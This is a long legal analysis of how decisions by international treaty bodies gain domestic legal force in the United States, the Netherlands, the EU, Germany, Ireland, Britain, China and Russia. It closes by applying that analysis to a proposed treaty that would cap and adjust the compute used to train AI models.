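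The 1961 treaty makes a listing effective for each country on the day it receives notice. By that standard, the United States was 67 days late when it acted in August, or seven months late if only the permanent order counts. The delay mattered less than it might have because a separate statute already let prosecutors treat close chemical relatives of a schedule I drug as schedule I drugs when someone sold them for human consumption.

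The 1971 procedure took much longer for CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a synthetic drug that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Another DEA rule with the same general title, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), gives the drug's history.

| Step | Two nitazenes (1961 treaty) | CUMYL-PEGACLONE (1971 treaty) |
|---|---|---|
| UN commission votes | 12 March 2025 | 14 April 2021 |
| UN notifies the United States | 9 June 2025 | 10 June 2021 |
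| Temporary US control | 15 August 2025 | 12 December 2023 |
| Permanent US control takes effect | 11 February 2026 | 13 May 2026 |
| From vote to temporary control | 5 months | 32 months |
| From vote to permanent control | 11 months | 61 months |

The treaty's 180-day deadline for CUMYL-PEGACLONE passed in December 2021, two years before any American order named the drug. Congress had created the temporary order for this situation, but DEA reported that those procedures "were not followed" and gave no reason. It had to use the ordinary process instead, and didn't ask HHS for an evaluation until June 2023. HHS took eighteen months to supply one, and DEA took another year to propose the permanent rule. The proposal received one comment, which supported it.

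Two cases can't establish a usual delay, and the nitazenes were the more urgent threat. But the cases do show why the other drug took longer. Controlling it required two departments to complete several steps, while the nitazene order needed only one agency's signature. The statutory backstop failed because nobody used it. A legal deadline has little effect if no one outside the government has a reason to enforce it, and a street drug with no medical use has no lawful industry or patients to complain.

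DEA sometimes acts before the commission does. In June 2025 it proposed temporary controls on seven more nitazenes, two of which didn't go before the commission until March 2026.

### Using the treaty clause without a new decision

In April 2026 Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used section 811(d)(1) to move some marijuana from schedule I to schedule III, which has much lighter restrictions. His order, published as DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), covers approved medicines that contain marijuana and marijuana that businesses handle under a state medical license. It took effect on the day of publication.

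The UN commission had not listed anything new. The government reasoned that the 1961 treaty already requires control of cannabis, so the Attorney General may choose its schedule and change it later. It relied on a 1972 opinion by Justice Department lawyers that the section isn't limited to new listings. The treaty requires a permit for each import or export of cannabis, but American law doesn't require one for every schedule III drug, so the order added a permit rule. The legal news service JURIST, in *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions*, called the method "an unusual legal mechanism" and noted that the order carried out an executive order President Trump had signed in December 2025.

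An opponent can fairly say that the treaty didn't require this change, since schedule I already met every obligation. The government can answer that the section's test is whether the treaty requires *control*, which it does. The wording supports the government on that point, but it supports the choice of schedule less. The schedule is supposed to be the one most appropriate "to carry out such obligations", and a President's policy on medical marijuana is a different kind of reason from carrying out a treaty.

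In *NORML v. DEA* (1977), a case brought by a group that wanted marijuana laws relaxed, the D.C. Circuit held that if more than one schedule for a drug would satisfy the treaty, DEA must still ask HHS for its evaluation. Ordinary American safeguards therefore apply wherever the treaty leaves room for choice. The 2026 order criticized the ruling for relying on legislative history over the plain text, but added that HHS had already supplied an evaluation in August 2023.

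An anti-legalization group and a drug-testing association sued within a week, filing Smart Approaches to Marijuana's *Petition for Review* (2026) on 4 May. Three states filed their own, the States of Nebraska, Indiana, and Louisiana's *Petition for Review* (2026), on 22 May. On 9 September, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the order while the case continues, finding that the challengers had not met the "stringent requirements" for a suspension (Angell, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*, 2026). In a brief of 24 November, opponents accused officials of "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*, 2026).

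However the D.C. Circuit rules, the episode shows a risk in how such laws are drafted. Congress let officials skip the usual procedure so that they could keep up with international decisions, and an administration then skipped it when there was no international decision to follow. Section 606(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act carries less of this risk, because only a new and faster schedule under the Montreal Protocol triggers it.

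### Ship pollution: the treaty as a criminal statute

The dispute over ship fuel in Alaska arose under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships of 1980. The Act bans violations of MARPOL, including violations of changes to its annexes once those changes bind the United States. The Coast Guard and EPA also write regulations, but the ban doesn't depend on them.

A knowing violation is a felony punishable by up to six years in prison. The court may give up to half of the fine to whoever supplied the information that led to the conviction. This reward matters because the best witnesses are usually crew members. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty in 2016 and paid $40 million after a newly hired engineer reported that a ship was dumping oily waste through an illegal pipe.

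Most prosecutions are for record-keeping violations. The United States generally can't prosecute a foreign ship for what it discharges on the high seas, so prosecutors charge the crew or the owner with failing to keep an accurate oil record book while in an American port. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, approved this approach in *United States v. Jho* (2008). As is usual, the charge rested on a Coast Guard regulation that repeats MARPOL's requirement.

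*United States v. Pena* (2012) relied more directly on the treaty. Hugo Pena surveyed a foreign ship on behalf of the country whose flag it flew, and a jury convicted him of knowingly violating MARPOL by failing to do the survey properly. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, upheld the conviction. But the duty to survey ships had been in MARPOL from the beginning. Neither case tested whether a company could face criminal penalties, such as prison for its staff, for exceeding a limit that the International Maritime Organization had recently adopted and no American agency had published. The Alaska fuel ruling of 2013 comes closest, but nobody in that case faced a criminal charge.

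### Wildlife: 90 days and no American signature

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) bars most commercial trade in the plants and animals listed in its Appendix I and requires an export permit for trade in those listed in Appendix II. The parties meet every two or three years and can change either list by a two-thirds vote. A change takes effect 90 days after the meeting for every party that hasn't entered a reservation, a formal statement that it won't be bound for that species.

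The Endangered Species Act bars anyone subject to American jurisdiction from trading in a specimen "contrary to the provisions of the Convention", meaning the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species. The Act's definition of the Convention includes its appendices, which list the protected species. The Fish and Wildlife Service, the agency in charge, doesn't reprint these lists in its regulations but refers traders to the official list that the treaty's secretariat keeps.

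At their meeting in Panama in November 2022, for example, the parties added the glass frogs, a family of small translucent frogs popular as pets, to Appendix II. The meeting ended on 25 November and the listing took effect on 23 February 2023. From that day an American dealer who knowingly imported glass frogs without the exporting country's permit risked up to a year in prison. No agency had to issue a rule first. (The Act's better-known list of endangered and threatened species is separate, and a CITES vote doesn't change it.)

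This is as close as routine American practice comes to letting a foreign vote govern companies directly. Congress did add a modest check. If the American delegation votes against a listing and the government then enters no reservation, the Secretary of State must explain in writing to two congressional committees why the administration accepted a rule it opposed. The committees can't undo the listing.

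The CITES arrangement is also easier to accept because CITES governs what crosses a border, and courts have long given Congress wide freedom to exclude goods. The Lacey Act similarly bars imports of wildlife taken in violation of foreign law. In *United States v. Molt* (1979) and *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), two appeals courts rejected the argument that Congress had given legislative power to foreign governments through the act, because Congress itself had decided what to keep out of American commerce. That reasoning would apply quite easily to CITES, but it would be harder to apply to a foreign limit on what a factory in Ohio may make for customers in Ohio.

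### Sanctions: the President may act

Section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 was the legal basis for the Rhodesian chrome embargo. When the Security Council decides on economic measures and calls on the United States to apply them, the President "may" restrict trade, finance and communications with the target to the extent necessary to do so. Willful violations now carry up to 20 years in prison.

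The President can act under section 5 within days. The Council ordered an embargo on Iraq on 6 August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order carrying it out on 9 August. For Rhodesia, the President acted 20 days after the Council's 1966 decision and two months after its broader 1968 decision. The Iraq order was quick partly because Bush had already imposed American sanctions on the day of the invasion, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress passed in 1977. Presidents often cite both statutes, so it is hard to tell how much section 5 achieves by itself.

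Section 5 gives nobody a way to force the President to act. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), the plaintiffs tried to stop American officials from dealing with South Africa over seal furs from Namibia, which South Africa occupied in defiance of the Security Council. The D.C. Circuit held that the Council's resolution was not self-executing and gave private citizens no rights they could enforce in court.

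The word "may" also makes section 5 easier to defend than a duty to copy the Council's measures would be. An elected official decides on every measure, and the United States can veto it in the Council beforehand, a combination few other treaty bodies offer.

### Trade rulings: Congress refuses in advance

Congress approved American membership in the WTO through the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994. The act explicitly denies effect to any provision of the WTO agreements that conflicts with federal law. It also bars private parties from suing, or defending themselves, on the ground that the government has violated the agreements. Only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for conflicting with the agreements, a power over the states that President Bush lacked in *Medellín*.

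If the WTO rules against an American regulation, the agency may change it only after the US Trade Representative, the President's trade negotiator, has consulted congressional committees and the agency has taken public comments. The new rule must then normally wait 60 days before taking effect, during which two committees may vote on it. In light of *Chadha*, Congress made these votes non-binding. Duties on unfairly cheap imports follow a separate procedure. The Trade Representative can ask the Commerce Department to produce, within 180 days, a new calculation that would satisfy the WTO, and then decides whether to put it into effect.

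A Dutch steelmaker tried to get around this in *Corus Staal v. Department of Commerce* (2005). It objected to "zeroing", a way of calculating duties that counted sales below the fair price but gave no credit for sales above it. The WTO had already ruled against similar calculations. The Federal Circuit, which hears trade appeals, refused to consider whether Commerce had complied with those rulings, because Congress had left that decision to the Trade Representative. After the US lost more WTO cases, Commerce dropped zeroing from its initial investigations in 2007 and from most of its later reviews in 2012.

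Congress sometimes complies with international rulings only under economic pressure. It repealed country-of-origin labeling requirements for beef and pork in December 2015, days after the WTO authorized Canada and Mexico to impose about $1 billion a year in retaliatory tariffs. Congress faced no such threat after a 2000 WTO ruling against an American copyright exemption for bars and restaurants, and it left the exemption in place for more than two decades.

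In the Clean Air Act, by contrast, Congress didn't mention the Montreal parties' decisions, even to deny them legal force, so the comparison doesn't settle what Congress meant.

### What decades of practice prove

Courts have ruled on the constitutionality of only a few of these arrangements. The Alaska court rejected the delegation argument in the MARPOL case, and the Supreme Court upheld a neighboring part of the drug law in *Touby*. In *United States v. Arch Trading* (1993), which arose from the Iraq embargo, the Fourth Circuit rejected a challenge to the emergency powers act.

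Supporters can argue that Congress has repeatedly passed laws that follow international decisions, that Presidents of both parties have enforced them, and that courts give weight to settled practice between the two branches. This practice is evidence of what the branches accept, but it does not bind the courts. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes even though Congress had written them into nearly 200 statutes over half a century.

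Courts have also said little about this because few people had both the money and the motive to sue. Nobody requested a hearing on CUMYL-PEGACLONE. Ship owners are usually charged under an American regulation, so they gain little by challenging the treaty. When an order under the drug law affected a large, lawful industry, lawsuits followed within six days. If a compute limit applied to a few wealthy companies, they would probably sue as soon as it took effect.

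| Law and trigger | Who acts at home | Duty or choice | Delay after the decision | Way out | Maximum prison term | Constitutional challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act: Montreal adjustment | EPA writes a rule | Duty | 12½ and 27 months to a final rule | None after the vote, short of leaving the treaty | 5 years | Court avoided the question for decisions of the parties; no ruling on adjustments |
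| Drug law, 1961 treaty: UN listing | DEA issues an order | Duty, with a choice of schedule | 10 months to a final order (nitazenes) | Ask the UN for a review | 20 years for selling a schedule I drug, more in some cases | No known ruling on the treaty clause |
| Drug law, 1971 treaty: UN listing | HHS evaluates, DEA schedules | Duty to meet the minimum, choice above it | 5 years (CUMYL-PEGACLONE) | Qualified acceptance | Same for schedule I, lower for milder schedules | No known ruling on the treaty clause |
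| Ship pollution act: MARPOL annex change | Secretary of State, by not objecting | Choice before the deadline, automatic afterward | About 16 months, set by the treaty process | Object in time | 6 years | Rejected by a trial court in 2013 |
| Endangered Species Act: CITES listing | Nobody | Automatic | 90 days | Reservation within 90 days | 1 year | No known ruling; similar challenges to the Lacey Act failed |
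| UN Participation Act: Security Council sanctions | President | Choice | 3 days to 2 months | American veto | 20 years | No known ruling; a challenge to the emergency powers act failed |
| Uruguay Round Agreements Act: WTO ruling | Trade Representative and agency, or Congress | Choice | Years, or never | Leave the law unchanged and risk retaliation | None | Little to challenge, since rulings have no domestic force |

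## How other legal systems treat the same decisions

In the United States, a treaty body's decision has domestic force only if Congress or the treaty makers have arranged for it. Dutch courts start from the opposite rule. Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, treaties and decisions of international bodies "whose scope may encompass everyone" bind people once the government has published them, according to *Constitution of the Netherlands*, a translation from the International Labour Organization's training center (ITCILO). Under Article 94, Dutch rules do not apply where they would conflict with such a decision.

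Dutch judges can enforce a treaty or international decision over an Act of Parliament, even a later one, so the Dutch parliament cannot undo a treaty's domestic effect by statute as Congress can. The same judges may not review whether an Act complies with the Dutch constitution.

### The Netherlands: what publication achieves

Dutch courts can apply a treaty even if it does not say that it has force in domestic law. In 2011 the government exempted small cafés without staff from the national smoking ban. A non-smokers' group sued under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which requires each party to adopt effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. An American court would probably have rejected the claim after *Medellín*, because the clause places the duty on governments and lets them choose the measures. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2014 that the required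 result was clear enough to apply, and it struck down the exemption.

The appeal court in The Hague went further in 2018. It interpreted the convention using guidelines that the parties had adopted in 2007, and held that closed smoking rooms in cafés were unlawful too. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2019. A treaty body's non-binding guidelines can therefore change what Dutch businesses may do, because judges use them to interpret a binding treaty.

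But these rulings only removed exceptions from a ban that Dutch law already contained. If the factory makes 90 tonnes a day after a treaty body has lowered the cap from 100 to 80, a Dutch judge who disregards the 100 tonnes in the statute has no other Dutch figure to apply. The judge could apply the cap of 80 only if the treaty body's decision is addressed to producers, and many decisions, like the Montreal adjustments, impose duties on states instead. A prosecutor would also need a statute that already made exceeding the new cap a crime. The Netherlands enforces United Nations sanctions in this way, through regulations under its Sanctions Act of 1977.

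Parliament's control comes earlier, because it must approve most treaties before they bind the country. A treaty that departs from the constitution needs a two-thirds majority. Parliament can also attach conditions about later decisions made under a treaty. When it approved the Schengen convention on open borders in 1993, it barred ministers from agreeing to a binding decision of the convention's executive committee until parliament had seen the draft and consented. Parliament's silence for a short period counted as consent, as in tacit acceptance, but the period ran before the committee voted.

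### The European Union: direct effect, and a position agreed beforehand

European judges have also accepted that a treaty body can make rules for courts to apply. In *S. Z. Sevince v Staatssecretaris van Justitie* (1990), a Dutch court asked the European Court of Justice about decisions of the association council set up by Turkey and the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. The council had decided that Turkish workers could keep working in a member state after some years of legal employment there. The judges held that such decisions have direct effect on the same terms as the agreement that set up the council, which means that the obligation must be clear and precise and must not depend on a further measure.

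Sevince himself gained little. He had worked during the relevant years only because he was appealing against the loss of his residence permit, and the judges did not count that as legal employment. For anyone designing a limit on industry, the ruling is more useful on publication. The Community had never published the decisions. The judges held that a worker could still use them against a government, but accepted that a government might not be able to apply them against a private person because they were unpublished.

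A decision can also bind governments without giving individuals rights they can enforce in court. *Taflan-Met and others* (1996) concerned another decision of the same council, on social security for Turkish workers. The European Court of Justice held that the decision had bound the parties since its adoption, because they had empowered the council to adopt it. The claimants still could not collect pensions under it, because it needed detailed rules that the EU had not yet issued.

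Treaty makers can rule out direct effect. The EU and Canada did so in their trade agreement, CETA, which has applied provisionally since September 2017. Article 30.6 bars anyone from invoking CETA directly in the parties' domestic legal systems (reprinted in the first CETA ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, 2016).

The EU exercises most of its control over these decisions before the treaty body votes. Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission proposes the position that the EU will take when a treaty body is about to adopt an act with legal effects. The Council, in which the member governments sit, then decides, usually by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. This simplified procedure does not cover changes to the treaty's own institutions.

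The European Parliament has a right to information but no vote. According to *Delegation to Treaty Bodies in EU Agreements*, the procedure involves neither ratification nor parliamentary participation. The procedure also applies more widely than its wording suggests. In 2014 the European Court of Justice applied it to recommendations of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, which the EU had not joined. The recommendations were non-binding, but EU wine law incorporated them, so the judges treated them as having legal effects. Germany had brought the case because it thought each government should decide for itself how to vote.

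### Germany: a national veto over the EU's position

More than 190,000 people joined constitutional complaints against CETA in 2016, and part of their case concerned its Joint Committee, which consists of representatives of the EU and Canada. The committee can decide to amend CETA's protocols and most of its annexes, and it can issue interpretations that bind CETA's investment tribunals. The protocols and annexes make up most of the agreement's text. It was unclear whether these amendments needed the parties' approval, because CETA provides only that the parties "may" approve them.

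Both sides must agree to every committee decision, so Canada cannot outvote the EU. But Germany has no seat on the committee, and the other member states can outvote it when the Council sets the EU's position. The committee could then adopt a change that Germany had opposed.

The complainants asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the German government from agreeing to CETA's provisional application. The court refused in October 2016, mainly because it thought blocking the agreement could do severe and lasting political damage. But it accepted that the committee might violate the principle of democracy, which no German government or parliament may give up, and it suggested safeguards. One was for the Council to adopt the EU's position on changes to the annexes unanimously. As a last resort, Germany could end provisional application on its own, and it had to tell the other parties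 that it interpreted CETA as allowing this.

Within about two weeks, the governments recorded in the Council's minutes that they would settle positions "by common accord" whenever a committee decision fell within the member states' powers. Germany and Austria also declared that they could end provisional application. The Commission added that it did not intend to propose amendments or binding interpretations before the German case ended.

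The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) rejected the complaints in February 2022. It reasoned that the common-accord statement made every position in the committee depend on the German representative's consent, which removed the danger during provisional application. It doubted that the committee's decisions would otherwise have enough democratic legitimacy and oversight, but did not decide the point. The court has therefore accepted one arrangement for a limited period but has not said what minimum it would accept for a permanent one.

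The veto may also protect Germany less than the judges assumed. The statement's wording covers only decisions within the member states' powers. The judges read it as covering any decision of the committee because of its drafting history, but other governments need not accept that reading. Where the EU has the power to act alone, its treaties usually require a qualified majority, and governments cannot freely replace that with unanimity. The European Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on an air transport agreement in 2015 partly for this reason.

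Requiring unanimity can also delay decisions. The Council could not authorize the signing of CETA on 18 October 2016 as planned, because the Belgian region of Wallonia had not allowed Belgium's government to agree. Wallonia consented nine days later, after further negotiations. The delay was short for a trade agreement that took years to negotiate, but Wallonia could have stopped the agreement by continuing to refuse.

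### Ireland: a court must be able to refuse

Each member state must also ratify CETA. In Ireland, the Dáil, the lower house of the Oireachtas (parliament), must approve any treaty that would cost public money, and no treaty becomes domestic law without legislation, according to the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest of the Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025). The government planned to ratify CETA after a vote in the Dáil, without a new statute or a referendum. Patrick Costello, a Dáil member from the Green Party, which was in government, sued to prevent this.

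He mainly objected to tribunals that would let Canadian investors claim compensation from Ireland for breaches of CETA. In November 2022 the Supreme Court ruled four to three that Ireland could not ratify the agreement under Irish law as it then stood. According to *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* (Doyle, 2023), the only objection a majority accepted was that Ireland's Arbitration Act made the tribunals' awards almost automatically enforceable in Irish courts.

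Three of the four judges in the majority thought parliament could solve the problem by letting the High Court refuse to enforce an award that materially compromised Ireland's constitutional identity or its duties under EU law. The three dissenters thought this unnecessary but agreed that it would be enough. The fourth judge in the majority, Peter Charleton, rejected this solution. In his judgment, published on BAILII, he objected to law becoming binding "by no democratic process in which the Irish people participate".

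The judges also disagreed about the Joint Committee. Hogan (2022), in *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*, accepted its power to amend CETA, because Ireland would have to consent to an amendment affecting the tribunals and the Dáil would vote on it. He objected to its power to issue binding interpretations. If a tribunal rejected a claim because it read a phrase in CETA narrowly, and the committee then adopted a broader reading, later investors could win claims that would previously have failed. Ireland would have to pay them, although the Dáil had never voted on the change. Hogan thought such an interpretation would usually amount to an amendment.

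In *NRDC v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit preferred agreements that interpret a treaty to those that add to it. Hogan took the opposite view, because the label "interpretation" let the committee avoid the approval that an open amendment would need. His concern is reasonable where the committee can choose the label and no court reviews its choice. But a majority of the Irish court rejected his objection to the committee, so his view is not Irish law.

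Doyle is skeptical of the rest of the ruling too. He counts one judge who objected to any automatic enforcement of awards, three who feared only awards that might offend Ireland's constitutional identity, and three who saw no constitutional problem. He concludes that no single ground of unconstitutionality had majority support. He adds that an award would reach an Irish court for enforcement only if Ireland had broken its promise by refusing to pay, so a judge who blocked enforcement would be protecting the state from an obligation it had freely accepted.

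An older Irish case is probably a bigger obstacle to a treaty body whose decisions have direct force. In *Crotty v An Taoiseach* (1987), the Supreme Court stopped the government from ratifying part of a European treaty because it restricted the government's freedom to make foreign policy. As Doyle reads that case and a later one, Ireland may accept obligations that limit its future choices but may not transfer a power that the constitution gives to an Irish institution. Making laws for Ireland is such a power, so Ireland would probably need a referendum to accept a council whose limits bound Irish factories directly, unless the EU had joined the treaty and the limits reached Ireland as EU law.

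The Irish parliament adopted a version of this remedy in June 2026. The Government of Ireland's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026) announced a new procedure, with safeguards, for enforcing investment awards, and said that the foreign minister intended to ratify CETA. Lynn Boylan, an Irish member of the European Parliament, challenged the plan in the High Court. The government's lawyer told a judge that the government did not intend to ratify without giving a day's notice, according to Waterford News' *Agreement reached on hearing over EU-Canada trade dispute*. The hearing began in October, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP's challenge to EU-Canada free trade deal* (2026).

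### Britain: what general words in a statute can't do

British courts give a treaty body's decision whatever force Parliament has clearly provided for, and in shipping Parliament has provided for a great deal. Ministers used to copy each change to the international rules into new regulations, and they fell so far behind that a House of Lords committee criticized the backlog. In 2015 Parliament amended the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 to let regulations refer to an international agreement as it changes. British lawyers call such references "ambulatory".

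Britain's 2020 regulations on sewage from ships refer to the relevant annex of MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, as amended from time to time. If the International Maritime Organization changes the annex and Britain does not object in time, the new rule takes effect in British law on the day it binds Britain internationally. A shipowner who breaks it can face a fine, although no minister has written a new regulation and neither house of Parliament has voted on the change.

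*Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010) concerned a less specific statute, the United Nations Act 1946, which let the government make any order that appeared "necessary or expedient" to carry out Security Council sanctions. Parliament did not have to approve such orders and had no procedure for annulling them. The Treasury used this power to freeze the assets of several men, leaving them and their families dependent on official permission for ordinary spending.

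The Supreme Court struck down one Treasury order and part of another, for different reasons. The first order covered people the Treasury reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. This went further than the Security Council resolution it was supposed to carry out, which did not require states to freeze assets on suspicion alone. The relevant part of the second order froze the assets of anyone on a list kept by a Security Council committee. It did what the Security Council required, but a listed person had no effective way to challenge the listing in court. The justices held that Parliament could take away the basic right to such a challenge only in clear words, and that the general wording of the 1946 Act was not enough. One of the seven justices would have upheld the second order.

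The European Court of Justice had objected to similar copying in *Kadi* (2008), when it annulled an EU regulation that froze the assets of people on the same list without giving them a fair chance to respond. Both courts reviewed the domestic or European measure that gave effect to the Security Council's resolution, and neither claimed to review the resolution itself.

Within about two weeks of *Ahmed*, Parliament passed an emergency law that restored the counterterrorism freezes. A broader 2018 sanctions law allows regulations to cover people on United Nations lists automatically. Under it, a listed person can ask the government to seek their removal from the list, and can challenge a refusal in court. *Ahmed* is therefore less of an obstacle to floating references than it first appears. The ruling also protected individuals from losing access to their money and to a judge. A company complaining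 that its daily production cap had fallen from 100 tonnes to 80 would have a weaker claim, provided that it could challenge how officials applied the cap.

### China: quotas under a State Council regulation

China's written law leaves much of this question open. The constitution lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, ratify treaties and important agreements, but it has no general rule on whether a ratified treaty has domestic force. The treaty-procedure law of 1990 requires the Standing Committee to approve several kinds of treaty, including any that conflicts with Chinese statutes. The State Council, the central government, can approve many others. An amendment generally follows the procedure used for the original treaty. The 1990 law has no separate procedure for later decisions that bind China without its further consent.

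Some statutes are more definite. China's marine environment law, for example, gives treaties on that subject priority over its own provisions, except where China has made a reservation. This could support applying a change to a MARPOL annex, but inferring a general rule from it would be risky.

China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 obliges the state to carry out its treaties in good faith. It also provides that treaties must not contravene the constitution and that carrying them out must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. Under Chinese law, the second condition could serve as an excuse for not complying, which might worry other governments.

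The same law contains a rule for binding Security Council sanctions. The foreign ministry publishes a notice, government departments and provinces take the necessary measures, and organizations and individuals in China must comply. The Council's decision therefore reaches companies through an official Chinese announcement. Because China can veto such sanctions before they are adopted, the rule is weak evidence of how China would treat a body that could outvote it.

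The ozone treaty offers better evidence. China carries out Montreal adjustments through a State Council regulation on ozone-depleting substances, issued in 2010 and most recently revised in 2023. The environment ministry and other departments prepare a national phaseout plan for the State Council's approval. The ministry then sets total annual quotas and divides them among companies. The 2007 adjustment required developing countries to freeze HCFC production and consumption from 2013, and China could meet that limit through quotas without a legislative vote on each step. A Chinese producer's duty comes from its quota, much as an American producer's comes from an EPA allowance.

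This system can lower a limit quickly, but that does not guarantee compliance. In 2019 atmospheric scientists traced a large part of an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, years after China had banned production of the gas. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. The foreign scientists could detect the problem without a Chinese court because they could measure the gas in the air.

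Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute or a State Council regulation as unconstitutional, so no Chinese judgment resembles *Costello* or the German rulings. The important choices are political, and the Communist Party and the ministries make them before the delegate votes. If those bodies support a limit, they have several legal ways to impose it, but if they oppose one, a company or a foreign government has no reliable legal way to compel them.

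### Russia: a bar on enforcement

Under Article 15 of Russia's constitution, treaties are part of the legal system and prevail over conflicting statutes. But a 2020 amendment to Article 79 prohibits enforcing an interstate body's decision in Russia if it rests on a treaty interpretation that contradicts the constitution. The Constitutional Court decides whether a decision falls under this ban.

The 2020 amendment confirmed a practice that had begun with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A 2015 law let the Constitutional Court declare such judgments unenforceable. In 2017 the court applied that law to a judgment awarding about €1.9 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had dismantled. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticized the amendment, arguing that a state cannot choose which binding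 judgments to carry out. That is correct under international law, but it does not help a claimant in a Russian court.

How the amendment would apply to a council that sets numerical limits is less certain. A treaty that expressly lets the council lower a cap from 100 tonnes to 80 needs little interpretation, so Russia's lawyers would have to argue that the council misread its powers. Given how the Constitutional Court has treated politically sensitive judgments, other countries would be unwise to rely on the distinction between applying a treaty and interpreting it.

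Russia does accept directly applicable decisions from a body where it has more control, the Eurasian Economic Commission. The commission sets tariffs and product standards for Russia and four other former Soviet republics, and its decisions apply directly in all five. A government that objects to a decision of the commission's executive board can have it referred to higher bodies that act by consensus, where Russia has a veto.

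### What control over the vote courts demand

Courts outside the United States have no common rule that a country must be able to veto an international decision before it can bind people there. Dutch judges, for example, do not consider how their delegate voted. But in most cases where a decision has had direct force, the country had some power to refuse it. The EU-Turkey association council acted only when both sides agreed. Britain can object to a MARPOL change before its courts have to apply it. The German judges were satisfied with CETA's committee only because they believed Germany had to consent to each decision.

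The EU is the main exception, because national courts enforce EU laws that their own governments voted against. Member states accepted this through constitutional amendments or special approval laws, and the Irish did so by referendum. Many EU laws need the consent of the elected European Parliament, and the European Court of Justice can annul them. Germany's constitutional court claims the right to disregard EU acts that clearly exceed the powers Germany transferred. An ordinary treaty body that can outvote its members would offer much weaker safeguards. None of the rulings described here involved a production limit that such a body had imposed directly on companies over their government's objection.

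When courts cannot secure control before the vote on a decision, some ask for a way to refuse the decision afterward, as the Irish majority did. A power to refuse may work for a compensation award, which affects one investor and one state, but it works badly for a common limit on production, because each country that refuses gives its own factories an advantage over the rest.

Treaty makers can avoid much of the difficulty by making a new limit binding on every state but leaving each government to impose it on its companies, though this is somewhat slower. China and the United States both carry out adjustments to the Montreal Protocol this way, despite having very different constitutions.

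## What happens at home when an international body lowers an AI compute threshold

No treaty yet limits how much computation a company may use to train an AI model. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft of one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join. The researchers admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it. But the draft has fifteen full articles, including a clause for changing the limit in an emergency, so it is possible to work out how that clause would affect an American company.

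The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Companies could train models freely with up to 10^22 FLOP. They would need advance approval for anything between 10^22 and 10^24, and governments would have to ban anything larger. The 10^24 ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much.

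### A thirty-day emergency power

Scher and colleagues made the limit adjustable to keep up with better training methods. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a training run of roughly 3×10^23 FLOP could achieve next year what takes 10^24 today.

A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would maintain the thresholds. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would oversee it. Normally the Director-General proposes a change and either country can veto it. But Article III lets the Director-General change a threshold immediately "where inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires both countries to agree. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 calls these changes "emergency updates".

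The draft leaves unclear whether the United States could cancel an emergency change on the first day, because one clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions while another provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General may impose the same change again on day 31. If so, the Director-General could keep emergency limits in place indefinitely without the Council's agreement.

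### What the draft leaves to domestic law

Under Article IV, each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the thresholds and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. A government that discovers a run above a threshold must report and halt it. These duties fall on governments, and no clause makes a changed threshold binding in domestic law or sets a deadline for imposing it on companies. None of the fifteen articles deals with ratification.

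The parties promise legislation only in Article IX, which covers banned AI research and requires them to enact or amend statutes so that they can punish researchers who break the rules. A company's lawyers could point out that Article IV contains no such promise. The contrast wouldn't excuse the government from its international obligations, but it would help persuade an American judge that Article IV isn't itself a ban on companies.

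Scher and colleagues evidently expect Congress to act. In their notes, they cite the ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act and the 1998 statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. They don't discuss how a statute would keep up with a threshold that can change overnight.

The gap could matter more here than under the Montreal Protocol. Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII lets a party respond to such attempts, as a last resort, with cyberattacks on the project or military strikes on its hardware. The response must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a data center because a training run slightly exceeded a limit set a week earlier. But China could still claim a treaty right to sabotage an American company's computers even if the company was obeying every American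 law.

### Who can change the number today

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. They don't ban training above the threshold, so they could implement only part of a treaty like the one MIRI has proposed.

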